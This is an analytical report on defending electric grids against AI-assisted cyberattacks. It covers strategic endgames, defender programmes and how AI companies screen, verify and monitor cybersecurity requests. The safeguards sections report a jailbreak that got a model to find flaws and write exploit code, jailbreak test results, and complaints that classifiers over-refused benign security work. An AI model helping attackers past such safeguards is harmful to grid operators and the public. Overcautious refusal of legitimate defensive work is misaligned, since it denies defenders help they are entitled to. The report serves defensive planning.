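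Convergence Analysis demands security because even a small yearly risk accumulates. If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A constant 1% a year gives about 63% over a century and more than 99% over five centuries. Convergence therefore wants the yearly risk to keep falling. If it started at 1% and shrank by a twentieth every year, the total risk over all future time would be about 18%. Convergence accepts that people may first need an easier strategy that only buys time.

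Nuclear deterrence does not meet this standard. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but deterrence works only as long as the leaders of nuclear states behave rationally.

### Three endgames

Convergence discusses three theories of victory without choosing between them. One is a moratorium, in which countries would agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and enforce the agreement by controlling access to computing power. Convergence thinks this would be secure if it worked, but it would require unprecedented cooperation. It would also do less for power grids than for humanity's survival, because people would keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded, and attackers already use some of those.

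The second theory is an "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI, or an agency equipped with one, that is powerful enough to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. Bertrand Russell similarly suggested in 1945 that the United States use its nuclear monopoly to force other countries to disarm. Few people would accept a permanent global enforcer just to prevent blackouts. Convergence worries that an AI leviathan could make its builders' mistakes permanent, and that nobody has settled who should build it.

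Defensive acceleration suits the grid best. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined the term for favouring technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Governments could pay for defensive research or prohibit some offensive technologies. The strategy was never a good option for nuclear weapons, because one bomb can't shield a city from another. An AI that finds flaws in software can help people fix them, though it can also help people exploit them. Convergence concedes that it is often unclear in advance which side a technology will favour, and that companies seeking profit won't necessarily develop the defensive ones first.

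### Two longer lists

Convergence also compares earlier lists of six good outcomes, by Hobbhahn and colleagues, and five theories of victory, by Räuker and Aird. The table matches the closest items from the two lists. Convergence itself doesn't pair the items in the last two rows, and it gives no match for "accident and regulation".

| Hobbhahn and colleagues | Closest item in Räuker and Aird | Would it stop people using AI against a grid? |
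|---|---|---|
| Controlling AI proves much easier than expected | One company builds a controllable AI and uses it to end the danger | Not by itself, since a controllable AI may obey an attacker |
| The first powerful AI is well behaved by chance | The same | Not by itself |
| Many technical and policy measures work together | International monitoring, cooperation between companies, or "muddling through" | Possibly |
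| An accident leads to strict regulation | None | Only after the accident |
| The United States and China lead global cooperation | International monitoring | It could restrain states and keep some AI from criminals |
| One government takes a clear lead in an "Apollo Project" | The United States uses its influence over other countries | Only if the leader also keeps its AI from attackers |

The lists agree more than their lengths suggest, because three of Räuker and Aird's five items correspond to the single item in which many measures work together. Räuker and Aird mostly sort strategies by who acts, which makes their list more useful to a planner. Hobbhahn and colleagues sort by outcome, and two of their six outcomes depend largely on luck. Convergence describes the idea that AI will be easy to control as more of a hope than a plan.

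"Accident and regulation" shows how a theory of victory depends on which disaster it is meant to prevent. Someone trying to prevent extinction could accept a lesser disaster that frightened governments into acting, but that lesser disaster may be the one a grid planner needs to prevent. A small blackout might still warn of a large one. After the 2003 blackout, for instance, the US Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards.

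### Does the idea fit a blackout?

One objection to the idea of an endgame is that people manage risks continually and never eliminate them. Convergence rejects this for existential risk, because any lasting risk of extinction will eventually lead to extinction. The objection is right for blackouts, because a country would recover from one. A 1% annual risk gives a 63% chance of at least one national blackout in a century, the same as for extinction.

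Success depends on how often blackouts happen, how many people lose power and how long they last. Suppose one country has a 1% chance each year of an attack that leaves 30% of its people without power for a week. The average person can expect to lose 0.01 × 0.3 × 168 ≈ 0.5 hours of electricity a year. A second country has a 5% chance each year of an attack that leaves the same share of people without power for one day, which comes to 0.05 × 0.3 × 24 ≈ 0.36 hours. Attackers would succeed five times as often in the second country, but its people would lose fewer hours of electricity on average.

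An average would not be enough as a target, because a week without power is probably much deadlier than seven separate days without it. Hospitals and water companies can often manage for a day on generators. A government might therefore also limit the risk of long outages, for example to a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that cuts off power to a million people for more than three days. Although nobody could verify that figure from the historical record, inspectors could check some of the things it depends on, such as how quickly utilities restore power in drills and how many sites staff can run by hand.

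This kind of goal changes each of Convergence's criteria:

- **Security:** The risk can stay above zero and need not fall forever, but it must not rise as attackers get better AI.
- **Open options:** The main concern is no longer the fate of civilisation. A country should still avoid paying for a safer grid with permanent surveillance, or depending on one AI company that it can't replace.
- **Plausibility and specificity:** These become stricter. The goal is modest and the participants are known, so a plan should name who does what and by when.
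- **Robustness:** A strategy may fail in some scenarios if the resulting outage is short. Utilities can learn from a failure, although attackers can too.

The argument assumes that the country recovers. In RAND's exercise, the players considered a Chinese attack on infrastructure an act of war. If a blackout led to a war between nuclear powers, the stricter standard would apply again. A theory of victory for the grid therefore has to cover how governments respond as well as how utilities restore power.

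### Four strategies and what they assume

Four strategies could contribute to this goal, each relying on different assumptions about open-weight models, non-state attackers, and utilities that are slow to change.

| Strategy | Open-weight models | Non-state attackers | Slow utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny attackers the capability | Developers don't release the most dangerous ones | They can't build or steal a capable model | The delay lasts long enough for utilities to improve |
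| Let defenders move first | They trail the models that defenders use | They mostly look for flaws that defenders can fix first | Utilities install the fixes in time |
| Deter states | They don't make attacks impossible to trace | Another strategy has to stop them | Utilities keep enough evidence to identify the attacker |
| Absorb attacks | Attackers will get them | Some of their attacks will succeed | Utilities prepare before a serious attack, even if slowly |

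### Deny attackers the capability

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need licences that record where each chip goes, and chips could check which country they were in and shut down if they had been smuggled. AI companies would protect their models from theft, verify the identity of customers who want access to dangerous abilities, and build in safeguards against misuse.

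This is the most specific of the four strategies, and parts of it are clearly plausible, since governments already restrict chip exports, but it is much less secure. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that once a developer releases a model's weights, nobody can take them back. They suggest an international ban on releasing the most dangerous models, but their example is a model with the skills of an expert virologist, not a hacker. They also consider it implausible to protect models from theft by the leading states.

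Training also gets cheaper. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that training GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. A rule for anyone able to build a model of a given ability would therefore have to cover more and more people. Controls on chips are even weaker against someone who only wants to run a downloaded model, because that takes far less computing power than training one.

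Denying attackers a capability can also keep it from defenders, because a utility needs many of the same skills to find flaws in its own systems. Verifying customers reduces this problem but doesn't help with people who use open-weight models.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their approach to non-state attackers as a temporary measure that mainly gives society time to become more resilient. That is a good reason to try it, but the time may be short. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months and a utility needs three years to replace a control system, restrictions on the newest models cover only a sixth of that time.

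### Let defenders move first

AI companies have begun giving defenders early access to their best hacking models. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. By 22 May, Anthropic and these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

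Fixing them was slower. Anthropic had separately scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but only 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

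In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that developers had fixed almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic's reply on the fixes is reasonable, because developers usually have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and many of the flaws were still within that period. Publishing details early would also help attackers. But outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for much of this, and Anthropic admits that the number of fixes is low partly because too few people are available to fix the flaws.

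A simple example shows why the number of fixes matters. Suppose a control system has 20 serious flaws and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently. The attacker then has an 88% chance of finding at least one. Fixing three flaws, about the same share as in Anthropic's open-source results, lowers that chance to 83%, while fixing 15 lowers it to 41%. The benefit could be larger in practice, because attackers with similar AI would probably find many of the same flaws that defenders had already fixed.

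Owners who can change their own code do better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. But a utility usually can't rewrite its control-system software, so it has to wait for the manufacturer to release an update and then find a safe time to install it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that infrastructure software can go without updates for years or even decades, sometimes because its maker no longer exists.

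Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, including some in the power industry. Many of them make software that others depend on. Including them is sensible because one fix by a manufacturer can protect many utilities. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have equally capable models within 6 to 12 months. The first defenders to join therefore had perhaps a year's head start, long enough to fix a lot of software but not to replace much old equipment.

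OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, puts more emphasis on organisations with little money. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical help, with electric grid operators among the priorities. OpenAI wants defenders to use the access within about six months. At the announcement in September, 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak. These figures measure access and don't show how well those organisations are protected. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that infrastructure operators have long lacked staff and time as well as money. AI can relieve some of the staff shortage, but someone still has to decide whether a change to running equipment is safe.

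The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, in July 2026. Government and industry engineers are supposed to check reported flaws, decide which matter most and avoid duplicating work, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and companies have no new duty to report flaws (National Law Review, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*). Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

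*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government had promised too much, although they said the programme could help organisations decide what to fix first. In late October a CISA official, Jay Gazlay, said Gold Eagle was preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. MeriTalk's report on his speech, *CISA Official*, does not give the number of completed repairs. CISA is also short of staff. It lost about a third of its workforce and has since added more than 200 people, with over 400 more expected, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

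Gazlay also said that organisations can safely ignore most flaws, which makes the low number of fixes less alarming. But he added that attackers get into infrastructure every day by familiar methods. A utility could install every update from these programmes and still let in an intruder with a stolen password.

Giving defenders a head start is plausible and keeps options open, since it uses AI's abilities without banning them. The strategy is specific about what AI companies should do but much less so about utilities. For lasting security, defenders would need a new head start with each generation of models and would need to install fixes before each head start ran out. GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* cites Verizon figures showing that the median time to fully fix a flaw that attackers are known to use is 43 days across all industries, up from 32.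 The strategy would also fail if a developer released the most capable model as open weights without warning anyone.

### Deter states

States are the attackers most likely to succeed in causing a national blackout, and the hardest to keep from getting AI. Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring them instead, though mainly from trying to dominate the world through AI rather than from attacking infrastructure. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, any state that sought such dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project. States would agree on which kinds of sabotage counted as more serious, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a war.

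This could conflict with protecting power grids. Their example scale includes a step in which a country launches a cyberattack on the power plants that serve a rival's data centres. They recommend building data centres far from cities so that attacks don't harm the cities, but a power plant may still serve other customers. A government that planned to use such attacks would also find it harder to persuade other countries that power plants should be off limits.

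A government can instead deter grid attacks directly, by threatening to punish the attacker. Suppose an attack would be worth $10 billion to a hostile state and the punishment would cost it $30 billion. The state should hold back if it thinks the chance of punishment is more than one in three. If AI made attacks harder to trace and cut that chance from 50% to 25%, the threat would no longer work. Real leaders don't calculate so precisely, but the example shows why deterrence depends on utilities keeping the network records needed to trace an attack, which small utilities may not do.

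Deterrence seems to work in peacetime, and it would not require countries to give up useful AI. It is much less reliable in a war, and it does little against people who don't fear punishment or whom nobody can find. Bernardi and colleagues note that, for this reason, terrorists may be more willing than states to attack infrastructure. A lower standard of security is acceptable when a country can recover from a disaster, so a government could reasonably rely on deterrence for part of its defence. It would need something else for wars and non-state attackers.

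### Make society able to absorb attacks

Bernardi and colleagues assume that dangerous AI will spread, and ask how society could reduce the harm. They divide measures into those that make harmful use less likely, those that stop an attack from succeeding, and those that limit the damage afterwards. For infrastructure, their examples include international agreements to prosecute attackers, sharing information about intrusions, backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid.

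This is the most robust strategy because much of it works no matter who attacked or what AI they used. A well-rehearsed restart also helps after a storm or an accident. The strategy leaves people free to use AI. Its preparations also last longer than software updates, because a crew that can run a substation by hand is still useful when a better hacking model comes out, although it needs regular practice.

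The costs make it less politically plausible. A utility pays for drills and spare parts every year, but most of the benefit goes to its customers, and only in a disaster that may never happen. Bernardi and colleagues warn that knowing what to do isn't enough, noting that governments took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. They offer their measures as examples and don't say which are worth the money. Their list is too vague to be a theory of victory until someone adds priorities, deadlines and funding.

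The strategy also has physical limits, since spare transformers help only if attackers damage fewer than the utilities have in stock. But a target for the length of outages favors this strategy over the other three. In the earlier example, the country with a 1% yearly chance of a week-long blackout could cut its expected loss of power by 86% by learning to recover in a day, even if it prevented no attacks.

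### Can a theory of victory make planning worse?

Describing a single endgame may give people false confidence, because the word implies an end, while attackers and AI will both keep changing. People who have committed to a strategy may also explain away evidence against it. For example, an AI company that believes in early access could count the flaws it has found as progress even if utilities install few of the fixes.

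Convergence responds that planners usually have a theory of victory anyway, and that stating it openly lets others criticise it. This is persuasive as long as the theory includes a way to tell that it is failing. For example, it is almost impossible to show that a plan to "make the grid resilient" has failed, but easy to check a plan to "restore power to 90% of customers within a day in an unannounced drill by 2028".

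Theories of victory can conflict. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need its most advanced cyber tools. If 300,000 had access and only one in 10,000 was malicious or had lost control of its account, attackers could get the same tools through 30 of them. Giving defenders early access would then undermine the strategy of denying attackers the capability. Restricting open-weight models takes a tool away from the small utilities that most need cheap help. Countries may also want incompatible outcomes. A government that sees American dominance in AI as a threat won't accept it as the safe outcome to work towards.

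Convergence suggests favouring measures that help under several theories, and concentrating on one theory, or a few compatible ones, only if there aren't enough such measures. There are many such measures for the grid. For instance, better records of network activity help utilities catch intruders early, governments identify whom to punish, and engineers decide when it is safe to reconnect. Combining strategies also makes each one's weaknesses less serious. If each of the four strategies independently halved the expected damage, together they would reduce it by about 94%.

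A portfolio still needs rules for changing course, or it becomes an excuse to do a little of everything. A grid planner's conditional plans might look like this:

| If this happens | Then |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches the best current hacking models | Regulators stop counting on denial and set deadlines for disconnecting old equipment from the internet |
| Reports of serious flaws in grid equipment outpace repairs for six months | AI companies and CISA move money from finding flaws to fixing them |
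| Attackers hit many small power sites in the same month | The government extends minimum security rules to small owners |
| War with a leading state looks likely | Utilities prepare to operate in isolation, and governments warn the other side about the consequences of an attack |

Conditional plans can fail because a warning comes too late. A utility that orders a large transformer when war looks likely may wait more than a year for it, and its staff can't learn to run a complex network by hand in a week. An AI company, by contrast, can cut off a suspicious customer within minutes. Planners should therefore start the slow measures now, whichever scenario they think most likely, and make only the quick ones conditional on a warning.

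## What stops a general-purpose AI model from helping to attack a grid?

AI companies try to stop harmful requests at several points. They train their models to refuse them, use separate AI systems to screen requests and answers, check who is asking, and look for suspicious patterns across many conversations. A company can cut off a suspicious customer within minutes of noticing them. All of these safeguards protect a service that the company runs, so they don't affect an attacker who has a copy of the model on their own computers.

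### The same question from an engineer and an attacker

Suppose someone asks an AI model to test whether the controllers in an electrical substation would accept commands from an intruder. A utility engineer trying to fix the weakness and an attacker might make this request in the same words, and a correct answer would help either of them. Security specialists call such requests dual-use.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026.

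| Category | Example for a utility | What Fable 5 should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sabotaging power equipment through its computers | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing the security of an industrial control system | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other available tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Installing updates, reading network logs, planning for disasters | Allow |

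The substation question is high-risk dual use. Anthropic says the legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and whether they have authorisation. A request can't prove either, because an attacker can claim to work for the utility. Fable 5 therefore blocks the question for both people.

Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that nobody can separate offensive from defensive skill this finely, and that the only sure way to stop people from getting around such filters is to remove most of the model's ability to write code. He is probably right about finding software flaws, where attackers and defenders need nearly the same skill. But defenders rarely need help sabotaging a power system, so a company can block that help much more strictly without inconveniencing many of them.

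### Training the model to refuse

The first obstacle is that the model may refuse to help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports results from a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, which use unusual prompts to try to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI made its fixed jailbreak tests deliberately hard. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), other AI models wrote the prompts, with instructions to get past GPT models, and OpenAI ran the tests without its other safeguards. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, so a good result is less likely to mean that Astra had only learned to recognise one attacking model's prompts.

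A 91.5% refusal rate would still be weak protection on its own. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. OpenAI also ran a stricter test, in which the attacker adapts to the model's answers and the model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Astra did better than earlier models, but the test gets harder to pass with more attempts.

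Refusals also hinder defenders. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw is real. An engineer may need one to persuade a manufacturer that a repair is urgent.

### Screening requests and answers

If the model doesn't refuse, a classifier may still block the answer. Classifiers are smaller AI systems that check a conversation, as it happens, for dangerous requests and answers. They sometimes let harmful requests through and sometimes block harmless ones, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

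Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

Attackers are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks come from honest people. Suppose 100 out of a million cybersecurity requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It would stop 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones.

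Security researchers noticed the effect as soon as Fable 5 came out. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, as saying that the model rejected "any request that could be tangentially cyber related", including one to read a blog post. Another researcher found that asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards.

The best-documented failure of these safeguards came within days of the launch. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, some much weaker, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

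That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence about unreported ones. Anthropic also wrote that researchers at CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. At the time, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses. But Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks.

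Several imperfect layers can be much stronger than one. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of harmful requests in OpenAI's tests. If a classifier independently caught 99% of those, fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests would get through (0.085 × 0.01 = 0.00085). The layers are unlikely to be fully independent, because the classifier may miss the same requests that the model fails to recognize as harmful.

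### How serious is a jailbreak?

The dispute over the Amazon finding showed that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The levels run from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could find it.

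A jailbreak scores 0 if it gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from existing tools, regardless of any other factor. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

The score is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it could mislead a company that used it to measure its safeguards. As freely available models improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower score, even though the safeguards are no better and the world is more dangerous.

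For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. That could limit further damage, but the attack would already have begun.

### Checking who is asking

Identity checks help distinguish an engineer from an attacker when both use the same words, which classifiers can't do. OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for cybersecurity customers in February 2026. The current access levels in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October, show how this works.

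| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into systems | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | The same for critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

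The utility's engineer could probably get Defense Access within days, and Anthropic thinks this level suits most infrastructure operators. But a realistic attempt to break into the substation's controllers would probably need Specialized Access. A utility doesn't automatically qualify for that level just because it runs a power grid, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. No level permits physical damage or any request with a stated malicious purpose.

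Applicants for the two higher levels must also have strong login security, background checks and controls on outgoing network traffic. These conditions make sense because anyone who steals an approved account gets its permissions. A specialist testing firm can meet them much more easily than a rural utility with one IT worker, which would probably have to hire such a firm.

OpenAI's rules are broadly similar. Before GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI offered three levels of access, and buying a contract did not guarantee the most permissive one. Approved customers could not share their access. When it released Astra, OpenAI initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

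Neither company has published how many malicious applicants its checks have rejected or missed. The checks probably deter criminals who don't want to give their names. They may be less effective against a state, which can set up a real company with real employees.

Defenders can also get help without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the company's strongest model in the background. The customer receives a suggested repair or an alert but can't ask the model for anything else. Anthropic's own product scans code and requires a person to approve every repair.

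A code scanner that supplies repairs avoids much of the dual-use problem, because a repair is far less useful to an attacker than open-ended help. But the company that writes the control software will benefit more from a scanner than the utility that runs the software will, since the utility may not have the source code.

### Watching for patterns

An attacker can split a job into requests that each look harmless. A request to explain an error message or tidy up code may be innocent, and a classifier that checks only that request has little basis for blocking it. The attacker's purpose may be visible only when someone looks at many requests together.

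Monitoring across conversations helps because weak evidence from single requests can add up. Suppose one security customer in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as engineers to make a certain kind of request. One such request raises the chance that the customer is an attacker to only about 1 in 5,000, but 14 independent requests raise it to over 60%. In practice the evidence would build up more slowly, because an engineer working on a substation for a month would also make many similar requests.

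OpenAI now monitors high-risk users across multiple conversations, and has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky. OpenAI hasn't published how many attacks these measures catch. Monitoring by one company also can't draw on evidence held by others, for example when an attacker uses models from several providers.

A company that confirms misuse can close the account and tell the authorities. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on people who had used Claude for cyber operations, weapons development, surveillance and fraud, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Such reports show that monitoring finds real attackers, but also that those attackers had got past the earlier safeguards, and they don't reveal how many others went unnoticed. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government quickly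 about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, which could help the authorities warn a utility even if the attacker has moved to another service.

Monitoring requires AI companies to keep records, which is awkward for a utility whose questions reveal its weaknesses. Anthropic requires most members of its verification programme to let it keep their data, though it exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data on systems they control. False alarms can also interrupt work. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra would sometimes pause or stop legitimate tasks, especially long-running ones.

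### Protecting the model itself

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the company's classifiers, identity checks or monitoring. OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and restricts who can access them, according to its system card. Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

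Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That is reassuring evidence of effort, but the number of issues raises doubts about how secure the systems were before. Nobody has published a test of whether these protections would stop a leading state, and Hendrycks and colleagues doubted in 2025 that any company's protections would. Stronger protection of the weights hardly hinders defenders, unlike refusals and classifiers, so a company has little reason to delay it for their sake.

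### Holding a model back

If a company doesn't trust a model's safeguards, it can delay the release. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened the safeguards. It then decided the safeguards were good enough to release Astra, which it rated Critical for cybersecurity.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a stricter decision to pause the general release of new frontier models until the company could improve its misuse classifiers. He said they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company also delayed training its next model by six weeks, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* makes clear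 that this was a separate decision.

The pause could still be consistent with Anthropic's confidence in June, when it described Fable 5's safeguards as the strongest it had ever applied, because a classifier that is good enough for one model may be too weak for a more capable one. If a model can do twice as much harm each time a safeguard fails, the safeguard has to fail half as often to keep the expected harm the same.

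A release pause is more convincing than a written promise because it costs the company money. But Anthropic hasn't said what score the classifiers must reach, so outsiders can't check whether it has met its standard when it ends the pause. The pause also covers only Anthropic's models, so an attacker could still use a competitor's model of similar ability if its safeguards were weaker.

### What governments can demand

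The EU has the broadest formal powers. Its AI Act requires companies to test the most capable general-purpose models they offer in Europe, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

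American states rely mostly on disclosure. California can penalise a large developer that breaks SB 53's disclosure rules or its own safety framework, but the law doesn't let the state test a model or block its release.

Disclosure works only if the published documents describe what a company does. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic for writing a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He fears that companies will submit one document for the law and follow another. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for activity that could get around another organisation's security.

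The most forceful government action so far didn't rely on any of these laws. After learning of the Amazon finding, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version for trusted defenders with fewer safeguards. The order came on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's release. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order.

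The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The episode showed that the government could take a model offline within hours, but also that acting without an agreed standard can do harm. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to protect their systems lost it for about two weeks, and if Anthropic's tests were right, the jailbreak that the government was reacting to gave attackers nothing new.

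Anthropic has since offered the government earlier access to its models and safeguards for testing, but this commitment is voluntary. Amodei wants a law that makes testing mandatory and lets regulators block releases. He also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A mandatory testing law could help with the problem that identity checks leave unsolved, because a regulator could compare how well different companies' checks work.

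### Models that anyone can download

A developer can't enforce any of these safeguards after publishing a model's weights. The developer can train an open-weight model to refuse, but people who have the weights can often undo that training. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks in SaferAI's tests.

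The main protection is that open models are less capable than the best closed ones. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Lyptus Research found a gap of 5.7 months in a study of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder. These groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's later estimate doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

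The gap also depends on the kind of work. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on AISI's short tasks but nearly seven months behind on its simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability during the first part of 2026. Attacking a power grid requires a long operation, so the larger estimates are probably more relevant. However, AISI considers its simulated network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

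Open models can also be very cheap. A full run on one of the simulated networks cost about $85 with the closed models AISI used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with the closed models. The low price matters most for attacks on many small, poorly defended sites, where a weak model may be good enough.

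### What does a lead of six or seven months buy?

GPT-6 Astra, which took over AISI's hardest simulated office network, came out on 3 September 2026. If open models stay six to seven months behind, one with similar abilities should appear between early March and early April 2027. These dates are rough, because open models might take longer to match an unusually large improvement. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag did not predict when open models would match the advances of April 2026.

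Six and a half months is about 200 days. The median time to fix a flaw that attackers already use is 43 days, so many organisations could repair an ordinary office system in time. Utilities could also close unused accounts, disconnect some old equipment from the internet and practise operating manually. Replacing control systems or large transformers would take too long.

The lead helps only defenders who have the better model. If a utility waits two months for permission to use it, its lead falls from six and a half months to four and a half. A manufacturer that finds a flaw on the first day but takes two months to write a patch loses the same amount of time. AI companies can lengthen the lead by giving defenders access before the public release, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

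Publishing a fix can also help attackers, because it shows them what was wrong. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, another open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox can update itself on most computers soon after a fix is ready, but a utility that has to wait for a safe time to shut down equipment might remain exposed for months. Finding more flaws could therefore make the utility less safe for a while.

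A utility that made no improvements would be in more danger each year even if closed models kept a constant lead over open ones. Lyptus estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models lagged the best closed models by 5.7 months, they could always handle tasks half as long. Defenders would keep their advantage, but the tasks open models could complete would still become about four times as long each year.

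Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious people. The same week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren is right that a utility shouldn't count on restrictions lasting. But the debate isn't moot if defenders make good use of the extra months that restrictions give them, and closed services also let the companies running them detect some attackers and warn their targets.

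### The case for open models

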